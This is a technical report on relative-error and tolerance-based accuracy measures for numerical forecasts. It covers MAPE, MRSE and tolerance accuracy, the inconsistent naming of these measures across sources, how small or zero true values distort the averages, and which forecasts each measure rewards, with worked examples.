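# Relative-error and tolerance-based measures of forecast accuracy

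## The measures and a worked example

Relative-error measures score a numerical forecast by the size of its error in proportion to the true value. An error of 5 is large when the true value is 10 but small when it is 1,000. Tolerance-based measures give the share of forecasts that fall within a set proportion of the true value, such as 10%. Businesses in particular have long used relative-error measures. *Making and Evaluating Point Forecasts* (Gneiting, 2010) tabulates three surveys of organisations, published between 1995 and 2007, in which 44% to 52% of respondents used the absolute percentage error. In a 1982 survey, it was well behind the squared error. Gneiting speculates that businesses use it because their forecasts mostly concern demand, sales or costs, which cannot be negative.

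Regression is the task of predicting a number, such as how many people will share a post or how long a program will run, whereas classification predicts a category. A point forecast is a single predicted number. Gneiting would rather have forecasters state a whole probability distribution, but accepts that decisions, reporting requirements and tradition often call for one number. Evaluators measure the accuracy of a model's point forecasts on a test set, a collection of items with known true values that were not used to fit the model. They compare each forecast with its true value and combine the differences into one score.

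The obvious score is the mean absolute error (MAE), the average distance between forecast and truth in the units of the data. It works well when the true values are of similar size. Hewamalage, Ackermann and Bergmeir (2022) point out in *Forecast Evaluation for Data Scientists* that an MAE of 10 is presumably quite good for a series that averages 1,000 and very bad for one that averages 1. The problem is worse when one test set contains both small and large values. Suppose the true values are 2, 10, 40, 200 and 1,000. Missing the largest by 5% adds 50 units of error, almost as much as forecasting zero for the 2, the 10 and the 40 together. MAE also changes with the units, for instance when sales are converted from one currency to another. It may still suit a retailer who cares most about the products that sell most, which Hewamalage and colleagues accept as a valid objective. But an evaluator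 who wants small items to matter as much as large ones needs a different score.

### Definitions

Write $y_i$ for the true value of item $i$, $\hat{y}_i$ for the forecast, and $n$ for the number of items in the test set. The relative error of one forecast is

$$r_i = \frac{|\hat{y}_i - y_i|}{|y_i|}.$$

A relative error of 0.05 means that the forecast is off by 5% of the true value. For a positive quantity, $r = 1$ means a forecast of either zero or twice the true value, and if forecasts are not negative, larger values can only come from forecasts that are too high. The units cancel, so converting currencies does not change the relative error, but the size of the true value does affect it. Baygin, Dogan and Tuncer (2026), in *Performance metrics in machine learning*, worked through a case in which every forecast is too high by exactly 1. The relative error is 2.000 where the true value is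 0.5 and 0.005 where it is 200.

Dividing by the true value requires that the true value not be zero and that zero on the scale mean "none of the quantity". Temperature in degrees Celsius fails the second condition. Forecasting 10°C when the truth is 5°C gives $r = 1$, but the same temperatures in Fahrenheit, 50 and 41, give about 0.22.

The mean absolute percentage error (MAPE) is the average of the relative errors over the test set:

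$$\text{MAPE} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} r_i.$$

A MAPE of 0.2, or 20%, means that forecasts miss on average by a fifth of the true value. Some authors report MAPE as a fraction and others as a percentage.

The mean relative squared error (MRSE) squares each relative error before averaging:

$$\text{MRSE} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} r_i^2.$$

MRSE is harder to interpret as a typical error. It equals the square of MAPE plus the variance of the absolute relative errors, so for a given MAPE it is higher when a model is accurate on some items and far off on others. Cao, Shen and colleagues (2019), in *Popularity Prediction on Social Platforms with Coupled Graph Neural Networks*, used it both to train a model and to score its forecasts of how many users would eventually pass on a message on the Chinese platform Sina Weibo.

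Tolerance accuracy does no averaging of errors. The evaluator picks a threshold $\tau$, the largest relative error that still counts as correct, and reports the share of items that meet it:

$$\text{Acc}(\tau) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbb{1}[r_i \le \tau],$$

where $\mathbb{1}[\cdot]$ is 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise. With $\tau = 0.1$, a forecast for a true value of 200 is correct anywhere from 180 to 220, and a forecast for a true value of 2 anywhere from 1.8 to 2.2. Higher is better here, whereas lower is better for MAE, MAPE and MRSE. How far outside the band a wrong forecast falls makes no difference to the result.

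### Two models on five items

In this example, two models forecast the five true values above. Model A is 5% too high on every item except the smallest, where it forecasts 8 for a true value of 2. Model B always forecasts 60% of the true value.

| True value | Forecast of A | Relative error of A | Forecast of B | Relative error of B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 8 | 3.00 | 1.2 | 0.40 |
| 10 | 10.5 | 0.05 | 6 | 0.40 |
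| 40 | 42 | 0.05 | 24 | 0.40 |
| 200 | 210 | 0.05 | 120 | 0.40 |
| 1,000 | 1,050 | 0.05 | 600 | 0.40 |

A's MAPE is $(3 + 4 \times 0.05)/5 = 0.64$, and its MRSE is $(9 + 4 \times 0.0025)/5 = 1.802$.

| Measure | Model A | Model B | Better model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean absolute error | 13.7 | 100.2 | A |
| MAPE | 0.64 | 0.40 | B |
| MRSE | 1.802 | 0.16 | B |
| Tolerance accuracy, τ = 0.1 | 0.8 | 0 | A |
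| Tolerance accuracy, τ = 0.3 | 0.8 | 0 | A |
| Tolerance accuracy, τ = 0.5 | 0.8 | 1.0 | B |

A has about one-seventh the MAE of B but about eleven times the MRSE. A has the higher tolerance accuracy at thresholds of 0.1 and 0.3, and B has the higher at 0.5. The forecasts are the same in every row, so the ranking changes only with the measure. Most people looking at the first table would probably say A is the better model, with one bad miss, but someone who needs to avoid being wrong by a factor of four might well choose B.

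A's single bad forecast is one of only five, so the size of these gaps means little. Reversals are common, though, and also occur between measures that don't divide by the true value. Baygin and colleagues compared a model that misses by 2 on all 100 items with one that misses by 0.5 on 95 items and by 30 on the other five. The second model is slightly better on MAE (1.975 against 2.000) but far worse on root mean squared error (RMSE), the square root of the average squared error (6.726 against 2.000).

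### Similar names for different measures

The word "relative" leaves open what the error is relative to, and authors have filled the gap in several ways. MRSE divides each error by that item's own true value. "Relative squared error" (RSE), in many software packages, has a different denominator, the total squared error of a forecaster who always predicts the mean $\bar{y}$ of the true values:

$$\text{RSE} = \frac{\sum_i (\hat{y}_i - y_i)^2}{\sum_i (\bar{y} - y_i)^2}.$$

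Hamner, Frasco and LeDell (2018) implement this version in the R package *Evaluation Metrics for Machine Learning*. Subtracting it from 1 gives the coefficient of determination, R², as *A First Step Towards Distribution Invariant Regression Metrics* (2020) sets out. On the five items RSE is 0.004 for A and 0.229 for B, so anyone who mistook a published RSE for an MRSE would rank the two models in the wrong order. Botchkarev (2018), in *Performance Metrics (Error Measures) in Machine Learning Regression, Forecasting and Prognostics*, also lists a second formula under the name RSE, which divides item by item and then sums the results. Hewamalage and colleagues give a third, which takes the square roots of the numerator and denominator separately.

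"Relative absolute error" also refers to more than one measure. In the R package, it is the total absolute error divided by the total absolute error of always predicting the mean. In *SURGE* (2025), a benchmark that has language models predict the output of code, it is $r$.

Other measures compare a model with a baseline, a simple forecast that the model ought to beat, such as repeating the last observed value. Relative MAE is the model's MAE divided by the baseline's, so a result below 1 means that the model did better. Hewamalage and colleagues reserve the term "relative error" for a model's error divided by the baseline's error on the same item, because a MAPE of 1% may be excellent for an erratic series and poor for a nearly constant one, and only a comparison with a baseline shows which. Gneiting uses "relative error" for the absolute error divided by the forecast. In work on scaling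 laws, which predict a large model's performance from small training runs, the term has the same meaning as in this report, as *DataDecide* (2025) records.

The choice of denominator is enough to change the winner on the five items:

| Measure | What divides the error | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| MRSE | each item's true value | 1.802 | 0.160 |
| RSE, common software version | total squared error of always predicting the mean | 0.004 | 0.229 |
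| MAPE | each item's true value | 0.640 | 0.400 |
| Relative absolute error, R package | total absolute error of always predicting the mean | 0.046 | 0.334 |
| Mean "relative error" in Gneiting's sense | each item's forecast | 0.188 | 0.667 |

Software engineers who estimate project effort call $r$ the magnitude of relative error, as in *Predicting Health Indicators for Open Source Projects (using Hyperparameter Optimization)* (2020), and its average the mean magnitude of relative error, or MMRE. Botchkarev's list shows that MMRE and MAPE differ only by the factor of 100 that turns a fraction into a percentage. Botchkarev also quotes the 2003 conclusion of Foss and three co-authors that MMRE "may have misled the entire software engineering discipline", so their criticism applies to MAPE too.

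MAPE sometimes refers to a different calculation. *On Your Mark, Get Set, Predict!* (2024), a paper on how widely posts spread, adds 2 to each count and takes logarithms before computing the percentage error. This changes the scores of 0.64 and 0.40 to 0.14 and 0.12. B still has the lower error, but by only 0.02, and neither number is comparable with an ordinary MAPE.

MRSE causes less confusion. Cao and colleagues report both MRSE and "mRSE", which is the median of the squared relative errors. The square root of MRSE appears as RRMSE in *A Computationally Efficient Learning of Artificial Intelligence System Reliability Considering Error Propagation* (2026), where it scores estimated parameters instead of forecasts, and elsewhere as the root mean square percentage error. Hewamalage and colleagues multiply by 100 before squaring, while Botchkarev multiplies after squaring but before taking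 the root, so model B would score 40 by the first formula and 4 by the second.

Tolerance accuracy probably has the least settled name of these measures. *auditor* (2018), the paper for another R package, credits Bi and Bennett (2003) with defining accuracy at a tolerance as the share of items whose loss is at most that tolerance, for any loss the evaluator chooses. When the loss is relative error, *LLMPR* (2025), which ranks petitions, calls this share "Tol-10% Acc.", and *LLMs Know More About Numbers than They Can Say* (2026) calls it "approximate accuracy" and uses a margin of 1%. The label R-Acc is also used but isn't standard, so readers need to get its formula and threshold from the paper that uses it.

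Some related measures define the tolerance band differently. *How Long Will My Language Model Run?* (2026), a benchmark for predicting running times, reports MAPE and the share of predictions within a factor of two of the measured time. This band allows relative errors of up to 0.5 for underestimates and up to 1 for overestimates. *Do Math Reasoning LLMs Help Predict the Impact of Public Transit Events?* (2025) uses the same tolerance in minutes for short and long delays. With a fixed tolerance of 10 units on the five items, A would score 0.8 and B would score 0.4, because B's errors on the two smallest values are only 0.8 and 4 units.

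Cao and colleagues instead use "wrong percentage error" (WroPerc), the share of items whose relative error is at least a threshold, which they set at 0.5. *From #Jobsearch to #Mask* (2020) uses the same formula and threshold for predicting the spread of posts during the COVID-19 pandemic. WroPerc is one minus tolerance accuracy except when there are ties, because an item whose relative error exactly equals the threshold is correct under $r \le \tau$ and also wrong under $r \ge \tau$. Ties are rare in real data, but every item for Model B is a tie at a threshold of 0.4, so its tolerance accuracy is 1.0 and its WroPerc is 100%.

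## How small true values and outliers dominate the average

In the five-item example, model A has the worse MAPE and MRSE because of one forecast, an 8 where the truth was 2. Rearranging the two formulas shows why a single item can count for so much:

$$\text{MAPE} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \frac{1}{|y_i|}\,|\hat{y}_i - y_i|, \qquad \text{MRSE} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \frac{1}{y_i^2}\,(\hat{y}_i - y_i)^2.$$

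MAPE is the mean absolute error with a weight of $1/|y_i|$ on each item, and MRSE is the mean squared error with a weight of $1/y_i^2$. The weights depend only on the true values, so they are the same for every model on a given test set. De Myttenaere, Golden and colleagues (2016) point out in *Mean Absolute Percentage Error for Regression Models* that any software for median regression, which minimises absolute error, can also train a model to minimise MAPE if it accepts a weight for each item.

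A forecast that misses by 6 has a relative error of 3 when the true value is 2, of 0.3 when it is 20, and of 0.03 when it is 200. The squared relative errors are 9, 0.09 and 0.0009. When the true value is ten times smaller, the same miss adds ten times as much to MAPE and a hundred times as much to MRSE.

The item with a true value of 2 accounts for 3 of the 3.2 total of Model A's relative errors (94%) and 9 of the 9.01 total of its squared relative errors (99.9%). The other four forecasts, all within 5% of the truth, have almost no effect on the MRSE. In A's MAE, by contrast, the largest item accounts for 73% of the total and the smallest for only 9%.

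Small items don't always dominate the average. Model B is 40% too low on everything, so its misses shrink along with the true values, and each item supplies exactly a fifth of both its MAPE and its MRSE. Small items dominate when a model's misses on them are proportionally larger than its misses on large items, which tends to happen if part of the error is a fixed amount of noise.

A larger test set dilutes one bad forecast only slowly. A relative error of 3 adds as much to the total as 60 errors of 0.05, or 3,600 of them when the errors are squared. If A had been tested on 100 items and were 5% off on 99 of them, a relative error of 3 on the remaining item would still account for 38% of its MAPE and 97% of its MRSE.

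### Small denominators and large misses

A relative error can be large because the true value is small, which makes an ordinary miss large in relative terms, or because the forecast is far off by any standard. People often attribute a high MAPE to "outliers", but either cause can produce it. The table starts from a miss of 6 on a true value of 200 and shows the effect of a smaller true value, a larger miss, and both together.

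| Case | True value | Forecast | Absolute error | Relative error | Squared relative error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 200 | 206 | 6 | 0.03 | 0.0009 |
| Small denominator | 2 | 8 | 6 | 3 | 9 |
| Large miss | 200 | 800 | 600 | 3 | 9 |
| Both | 2 | 602 | 600 | 300 | 90,000 |

The second and third rows contribute equally to MAPE and MRSE. An evaluator should probably distinguish them, since a miss of 6 may not matter, while a forecast of 800 for a true value of 200 suggests that something is wrong with the model. The simplest check is to list the items with the largest relative errors and look at their absolute errors too. Each cause alone multiplies the relative error by 100 and its square by 10,000. In the last row, where both causes are present, the relative error is multiplied by 10,000 and its square by 100 million.

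A simulation by de Myttenaere and colleagues comes close to isolating the effect of the denominator. They drew 1,000 training points and 1,000 test points from a wavy curve with random noise, fitted a model by minimising absolute error, and repeated this after raising the whole curve by various constants. Raising the curve changes neither its shape nor the noise, and the fitted models looked roughly the same apart from the shift. But the MAPE fell from 187.78% with a shift of 0.1 to 51.39% with a shift of 1, 4.80% with a shift of 5 and 0.24% with a shift of 100. For shifts of 5 or more, MAPE multiplied by the shift is about 0.24, as it would be if the average absolute error stayed at 0.24. Models with MAPEs of 4.80% and 0.24% can therefore be equally good. With no shift, the MAPE was 128.62%, lower than with a shift of 0.1, probably because a few test points near zero dominate the average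 when the shift is small.

### When the average has no stable value

Someone who reports an MRSE on 1,000 test items normally hopes that another 1,000 items from the same source would give a similar score. This requires the squared relative error to have a finite expected value, but for some quantities the expected value is infinite.

Take a fixed forecast $c > 0$, such as a historical median, for an outcome $Y$ that can be any positive number. When $Y$ is close to zero, the miss is close to $c$, so the squared relative error is about $c^2/y^2$. Suppose the probability density of $Y$ near zero is roughly constant at some $f_0 > 0$. Outcomes between a tiny value $\varepsilon$ and a small value $\delta$ then contribute about

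$$\int_{\varepsilon}^{\delta} \frac{c^2}{y^2}\, f_0\, dy = c^2 f_0\left(\frac{1}{\varepsilon} - \frac{1}{\delta}\right)$$

to the expected MRSE. As $\varepsilon$ goes to zero this grows without limit, so the expected MRSE is infinite. The same calculation for MAPE gives $c f_0 \ln(\delta/\varepsilon)$, which also grows without limit, though far more slowly.

De Myttenaere and colleagues work out exactly when the expected MAPE is finite. For a positive outcome, the sum

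$$\sum_{k=1}^{\infty} k \, P\!\left(\frac{1}{k+1} < Y \le \frac{1}{k}\right)$$

must be finite. The sum cuts the range from 0 to 1 into ever thinner slices. In slice $k$ the weight $1/Y$ is about $k$, so the probability of landing there has to fall fast enough to compensate. If the probability of an outcome below $\varepsilon$ is $\varepsilon$, the sum diverges, and every forecast except zero has an infinite expected MAPE. If the probability is $\varepsilon^2$, the sum converges. Even then the expected MRSE is infinite, because the density near zero is $2y$ and the integral of $2y/y^2$ still diverges. A data source can therefore have a well-defined MAPE and no well-defined MRSE.

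The conditions are easy to compare for the gamma distribution, a common model for positive quantities such as waiting times. Its density is proportional to $y^{k-1}e^{-y/\theta}$, where $\theta$ sets the scale and the shape $k$ controls how much probability lies near zero. The expected value of $1/Y^p$ is finite only if $k$ is greater than $p$. Expected MAPE involves $1/Y$, and expected MRSE involves $1/Y^2$. The variance of an MRSE estimate involves the fourth power of the relative error, and so $1/Y^4$. The standard deviation of a gamma-distributed outcome is $1/\sqrt{k}$ times its mean, so each condition limits how variable the outcome can be relative to its mean.

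| Quantity, for a fixed positive forecast | Finite when | Standard deviation of the outcome, relative to its mean |
|---|---|---|
| Expected MAPE | k > 1 | below 100% |
| Expected MRSE, and the variance of a MAPE estimate | k > 2 | below 71% |
| Variance of an MRSE estimate | k > 4 | below 50% |

The MRSE grows large before it becomes infinite. If the forecast equals the mean of the distribution, the expected MRSE is $(k+2)/((k-1)(k-2))$, which is 0.17 for $k = 10$, 0.58 for $k = 5$, 2.5 for $k = 3$ and about 37 for $k = 2.1$.

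On a finite test set with no zeros, the formula always returns a finite number, so an evaluator can't tell from the score alone that its expected value is infinite. However, the score depends on the number of items in the test set. With $k = 1$, the smallest of $n$ true values is typically about $1/n$ of the mean. If the forecast is the mean, that item has a relative error of about $n$ and a squared relative error of about $n^2$, which adds about $n$ to the MRSE after averaging. For the same forecast and kind of data, a test set ten times as large will therefore tend to have an MRSE about ten times as high. MAPE rises more slowly, by about 2.3 for each tenfold increase in test set size.

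For $k$ between 2 and 4, the MRSE converges as the number of items grows, but slowly. Halving the noise in an average usually takes four times as many items, whereas with $k = 3$ it takes about eight times as many. The usual standard error is unreliable here because it estimates a variance that is infinite. Two models' MRSEs can differ a lot because of only one or two small true values.

These results are for a forecast that doesn't vary with the outcome. A model that can predict which items will be small can do better, and model B, which always forecasts 60% of the truth, would have an MRSE of 0.16 under any distribution. For other models, the relevant distribution is that of the outcome given the information the model has about the item. Positive counts are also safer than continuous quantities in that they can't be below 1. A forecast of 50 therefore can't have a relative error above 49,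 and the expected MRSE is finite if the forecasts have an upper limit, though it can still depend mostly on the ones and twos.

### Error by size of the true value

Breaking the error down by the size of the true value shows how much small values dominate the average in practice. Croft and Sack (2022) did this in *Predicting the Citation Count and CiteScore of Journals One Year in Advance* for forecasts of academic journals' citation counts for the following year. Their data cover 24,557 journals, with a mean of 2,880 citations a year and a maximum of 832,260 in 2020. Because journals differ so much in size, Croft and Sack used MAPE to choose between versions of each model.

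Croft and Sack grouped the test journals by citation count and found that percentage error fell as the counts rose. This was true of their best model, a neural network that processes each journal's history year by year, and of a baseline that repeats last year's figure. Journals with fewer than 100 citations had a high percentage error despite a low absolute error. The small denominator explains only part of this. The baseline's error is the change from one year to the next, so its higher percentage error for small journals means that their counts change more in proportion. Croft and Sack suggest that citations to one paper that attracts a lot of attention can make up a large part of a small journal's annual total.

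The network improved on the baseline more in MAE, which fell by 42.1%, from 426 to 247 citations, than in MAPE, which fell by 24.1%, from 12.53% to 9.51%. Its advantage was greatest for the most-cited journals, where it roughly halved the percentage error, but those journals have little weight in a MAPE. The ranking of two other methods also depended on the measure. A simple extrapolation from the past five years had a lower MAE than linear regression (282 against 286) but a higher MAPE (12.18% against 10.24%). Croft and Sack attribute this to the influence of journals with very large citation counts on the MAE.

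Small journals did not dominate the MAPE in this study. The network's average relative error was 1.6 times its median relative error, whereas its average absolute error was 3.7 times its median absolute error. Citation counts change slowly and the network's predictions were seldom far off, so dividing by the true value made the errors more even, as MAPE is meant to do.

Retweets are harder to predict. *Incomplete Gamma Integrals for Deep Cascade Prediction* (Dutta, Mittal and colleagues, 2021) uses the first six hours of activity after a tweet to forecast the size of its retweet cascade, the chain of reposts that follows it, at 24 hours. The paper's model, GammaCas, had a MAPE of 25.06%, compared with 60.69% for DeepCas, an earlier neural network. TiDeH and SEISMIC, which treat retweets as random events that trigger further retweets, had MAPEs of 77.90% and 138.86%.

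Dutta and colleagues also plotted the mean, spread and extremes of these four models' percentage errors at different cascade sizes. The plots show TiDeH and SEISMIC overshooting. Small denominators can't be the main reason, because they had discarded every cascade with fewer than 10 retweets. A miss of 6 retweets therefore gave a relative error of at most 0.6, and a relative error above 1 required a forecast of more than 20. Models of this type often overestimated by an order of 10³ to 10⁴. This presumably means retweets, not multiples, because if a fifth of forecasts were a thousand times too high, they alone would push the MAPE to about 20,000%.

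The cut-off at 10 retweets makes MAPE less sensitive to small true values, but the result then measures only how well a model predicts the size of posts that have already had some success. It would not show whether the model had forecast 500 retweets for a post that got two. *Exploring limits to prediction in complex social systems* (2016) analyses another set of Twitter data, in which the same cut-off would remove over 97% of cascades. The paper argues that a realistic prediction task should preserve the skew towards tiny cascades.

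In *Omniwise*, Wang, Awad and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned a small language model to predict, from the code of a GPU kernel (a program that runs on a graphics processor), quantities such as the memory bandwidth it will use. Each quantity is divided by a fixed ceiling, so 0.05 means 5% of the maximum. For reads and writes to the GPU's main memory, over 95% of the training values were below 0.05. Wang and colleagues report that relative error became unstable when the true value was close to zero, and that a small number of predictions had unusually high relative errors despite being "qualitatively reasonable". They reported the share of predictions within tolerances ranging from 2% to 10% of the true value, which limits how much any one of these predictions can affect the score. For main-memory bandwidth, 92.9% of predictions for reads and 93.8% for writes were within 10%.

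Rounding probably contributes to the instability. The printed example from the training data gives each value to three decimals, and the ceiling for bandwidth is 16,384 gigabytes per second, so a difference of one in the last digit is about 16 gigabytes per second. A difference of 0.001 is a relative error of 0.2% for a true value of 0.500, 4.5% for the example's main-memory bandwidth of 0.022, and 50% for its arithmetic intensity at the first cache level, which is 0.002. For true values below 0.010, any forecast in this format that isn't an exact match is more than 10% off. This may be why the score for arithmetic intensity at the first cache level is 99.8% at every tolerance from 2% to 10%. If most of its values are that small, all five tolerances require an exact match.

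### True values of exactly zero

The relative error is undefined when the true value is zero. A forecast of 0.1 gives 0.1/0, and a perfect forecast gives 0/0. De Myttenaere and colleagues set the first to infinity and the second to 1. This is convenient for their proofs because a forecast of zero then always has a relative error of 1, but it also gives a perfect forecast of zero the same error as a forecast that is off by 100%, which few evaluators would want in a published score.

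Common software libraries differ in how they handle a true value of zero. In that case, the *mean_absolute_percentage_error* function in scikit-learn, a widely used Python library, divides by a tiny constant, about $2.2 \times 10^{-16}$, and returns a huge number instead of infinity. Its documentation includes an example with four forecasts. Three have relative errors of 0.2, 0 and 0.14, which average 0.11. The fourth is a forecast of 0.1 for a true value of 0, and with it included the function returns 112,589,990,684,262.48.

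TensorFlow's *tf.keras.losses.MAPE* uses a constant of $10^{-7}$. On the same four items, its formula gives about 250,000 as a fraction, which is 450 million times smaller than scikit-learn's result and just as meaningless. TorchMetrics' *Mean Absolute Percentage Error (MAPE)* also divides by a small constant when the true value is smaller than that constant. With any of these functions, a score for data that contain zeros is essentially the sum of the forecasts on the zero items, divided by the number of items and multiplied by an enormous constant, so errors on the other items have almost no effect. If a model forecasts exactly 0 for every true zero, those items add nothing to the score.

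Other packages give no score in such cases. Darts, a Python library for time series, raises an error if any true value is zero and recommends a measure that divides by a baseline's error. In a 2021 version of Prophet, a forecasting package from Facebook, the R code omits MAPE from its results and displays a message about the omission if any true value is closer to zero than $10^{-8}$. It also omits the median percentage error, although one zero among hundreds of items would hardly change a median.

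A third approach is to drop items whose true values are zero or close to it. A function in the research package mlproject ignores every true value smaller than 0.00001 and warns that the result may not represent the whole data set. On scikit-learn's four items this rule gives a plausible 0.11, but the score would be the same whether the forecast for the zero item was 0.1 or 10,000. If a shop drops products with no sales from its MAPE, the score won't reflect any overstocking of them. Someone comparing MAPEs from two papers therefore needs to know how many zeros the data contained and which of these rules the software applied.

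## Which forecast each measure rewards

A forecaster who is uncertain about an outcome still has to give one number, and the best number depends on how the evaluator will score it. Suppose a shop will sell either 50 or 200 units next month, with equal probability. A forecast of 50 has an expected relative error of 0.375, because half the time it is right and half the time it is 75% too low. A forecast of 200 has an expected relative error of 1.5, because it is 300% too high whenever the shop sells only 50. No forecast does better than 50 on MAPE. On mean squared error the best forecast is 125, the average of the two outcomes, even though the shop will not sell 125 units.

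Under MAPE, a forecast of 50 has the lowest expected error as long as the chance of selling 50 is above 20%, even if selling 200 is much more likely.

The optimal forecast under a measure is the number with the lowest expected error, or the highest expected accuracy, when the forecaster knows the distribution of outcomes. Statisticians call it the Bayes rule. Real forecasters don't know the distribution exactly, but the optimal forecast shows what kind of forecast they have an incentive to give under that measure.

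### Deriving the optimal forecasts

The unknown outcome $Y$ is always positive here and has probability density $f$, and $x$ is the forecast. $E[\cdot]$ is the average over all possible outcomes and $P$ is a probability.

The expected squared error of a forecast $x$, $E[(x-Y)^2]$, has slope $2(x - E[Y])$ in $x$. This is zero when $x$ equals the mean, so the mean is the optimal forecast.

Raising the forecast $x$ by a small step increases the absolute error by that step when the outcome $Y$ is below $x$ and reduces it by the same amount when $Y$ is above $x$. The slope of the expected absolute error is therefore $P(Y<x) - P(Y>x)$, which is zero at the median.

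The same argument works for MAPE, except that each outcome has a weight of $1/Y$. The expected error is smallest when the outcomes below $x$ have the same total weight as those above it. The optimal forecast is therefore the median of the distribution with density proportional to $f(y)/y$. Gneiting calls it the median of order −1. In the shop example the weights are 1/50 and 1/200, so the outcome of 50 has four-fifths of the total weight.

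For MRSE, expanding the square gives a parabola in $x$:

$$E\left[\frac{(x-Y)^2}{Y^2}\right] = x^2\,E\left[\frac{1}{Y^2}\right] - 2x\,E\left[\frac{1}{Y}\right] + 1.$$

Its lowest point is at

$$x^* = \frac{E[1/Y]}{E[1/Y^2]},$$

a result that Park and Stefanski (1998), in *Relative-error prediction*, were the first of these sources to derive. It is the mean of the distribution after reweighting by $1/y^2$. In the shop example it is 58.8. Jones, Park and colleagues (2008), in *Relative error prediction via kernel regression smoothers*, note that it is always smaller than the ordinary mean. This follows because the weights are largest for the smallest outcomes.

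Both results are cases of a general theorem in Gneiting's paper. If an evaluator multiplies any measure by a weight $w(y)$ that depends only on the outcome, the optimal forecast becomes the one that would be optimal under the original measure if the outcome had density proportional to $w(y)f(y)$ instead of $f(y)$. Dividing by the true value gives more weight to small outcomes, so the optimal forecast moves down.

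Tolerance accuracy needs a different argument because it has no error to average. A forecast $x$ is correct when $|x - Y| \le \tau Y$, which is the same as

$$\frac{x}{1+\tau} \le Y \le \frac{x}{1-\tau}.$$

The optimal forecast is the $x$ whose band, the range of outcomes for which $x$ is correct, contains the most probability. With $\tau = 0.3$, a forecast of 100 is correct for any outcome between 76.9 and 142.9. The band of 180 to 220 in the earlier definition was instead the range of correct forecasts for one true value.

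The top of the band is always $(1+\tau)/(1-\tau)$ times the bottom, so the band has a fixed width on a logarithmic scale, and changing the forecast shifts it. Its centre on that scale is $x/\sqrt{1-\tau^2}$, a little higher than the forecast $x$. The best forecast is therefore the centre of the best band multiplied by $\sqrt{1-\tau^2}$.

Gneiting discusses a similar rule that Henderson, Jones and Stare proposed in 2001 for predicting how long people will survive. Under their rule, a prediction is correct if the true lifetime is within a factor of two of the prediction. That band is centred on the prediction on the logarithmic scale, so no correction is needed.

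### The lognormal example

The lognormal distribution is a common model for quantities that vary by large factors. The logarithm of such a quantity is normally distributed, so the median $m$ and the standard deviation of the logarithm, $\sigma$, determine the distribution. With a median of 100 and $\sigma = 1$, about two-thirds of outcomes are between 37 and 272.

Reweighting this distribution by $1/y$ moves the centre of the bell curve on the log scale down by $\sigma^2$ without changing its shape, so the MAPE optimum is $m\exp(-\sigma^2)$. For MRSE, the formulas $E[1/Y] = \exp(\sigma^2/2)/m$ and $E[1/Y^2] = \exp(2\sigma^2)/m^2$ give an optimum of $m\exp(-3\sigma^2/2)$. For tolerance accuracy, the best band on the log scale is centred on the median because the bell curve is symmetric and highest there, so the optimum is $m\sqrt{1-\tau^2}$.

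| Measure | Optimal forecast | σ = 0.5 | σ = 1 | σ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squared error | m exp(σ²/2), the mean | 113.3 | 164.9 | 738.9 |
| Absolute error | m, the median | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| MAPE | m exp(−σ²) | 77.9 | 36.8 | 1.8 |
| MRSE | m exp(−3σ²/2) | 68.7 | 22.3 | 0.25 |
| Tolerance accuracy, τ = 0.3 | m √(1−τ²) | 95.4 | 95.4 | 95.4 |
| Tolerance accuracy, τ = 0.5 | m √(1−τ²) | 86.6 | 86.6 | 86.6 |

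With $\sigma = 1$, the mean is more than seven times the MRSE optimum, although each is the best forecast of the same outcome under its own measure. 84% of outcomes are above the MAPE optimum of 36.8, and 93% are above the MRSE optimum of 22.3. The gap grows quickly with uncertainty. When the forecaster knows little about the outcome ($\sigma = 2$), the best forecast under MRSE is about one four-hundredth of the median.

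The forecast that maximizes expected tolerance accuracy doesn't depend on $\sigma$ here, and it is close to the median. Forecasting the median, 100, instead of the optimal 95.4 or 86.6 lowers expected accuracy by less than half a percentage point at either threshold. Even the best forecast, however, is within 30% of the truth only about a quarter of the time.

The next table gives the expected scores of several fixed forecasts when $\sigma = 1$.

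| Forecast | RMSE | MAE | MAPE | MRSE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 164.9 (mean) | 216.1 | 126.3 | 1.97 | 15.6 |
| 100 (median) | 225.6 | 112.6 | 1.13 | 5.09 |
| 36.8 (MAPE optimum) | 251.2 | 132.3 | 0.68 | 0.79 |
| 22.3 (MRSE optimum) | 258.9 | 143.5 | 0.73 | 0.63 |
| 0 | 271.8 | 164.9 | 1 | 1 |

Forecasting the median gives a worse MAPE than forecasting zero. On MRSE, every fixed forecast above 44.6 does worse than zero, even though 44.6 is less than half the median of 100. MRSE is a parabola in the forecast, symmetric about its optimum, so it equals 1 both at zero and at twice the optimum.

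In this example, the forecast that maximizes tolerance accuracy is near the median only because the distribution has a single, symmetric peak on the logarithmic scale. Suppose instead that a post has a 40% chance of getting 10 to 12 shares and a 60% chance of getting 100 to 10,000, spread evenly on the logarithmic scale. The median is about 215. With $\tau = 0.3$, a forecast of 215 is correct about 8% of the time and a forecast of 11 is correct 40% of the time. The measure therefore favors a forecast of 11 shares, even though the post will probably get at least 100.

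### Why the averages favour low forecasts

Only forecasts that are too high can have relative errors above 1, and those errors have no upper limit. When the true value is 100, a forecast of 10 has a relative error of 0.9 and a forecast of 1,000 has a relative error of 9, although both are wrong by a factor of ten. Squaring these errors gives 0.81 and 81.

Forecasting zero for every item gives a MAPE and an MRSE of exactly 1 on any test set without zeros. In the five-item example, model A has a worse MRSE than the zero forecast, 1.802, even though four of its five forecasts are within 5% of the truth. Its MAPE is better, at 0.64.

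Forecasting the same low number for every item scores even better. For the five true values (2, 10, 40, 200 and 1,000), the constant forecast with the lowest MRSE is 2.42, which scores 0.69. Forecasting the median, 40, for every item gives an MRSE of 74.3. On MAPE, the best constant is 2, which scores 0.75, against 4.75 for the median. Using the median as a baseline would therefore make almost any model that forecasts low look good on these measures.

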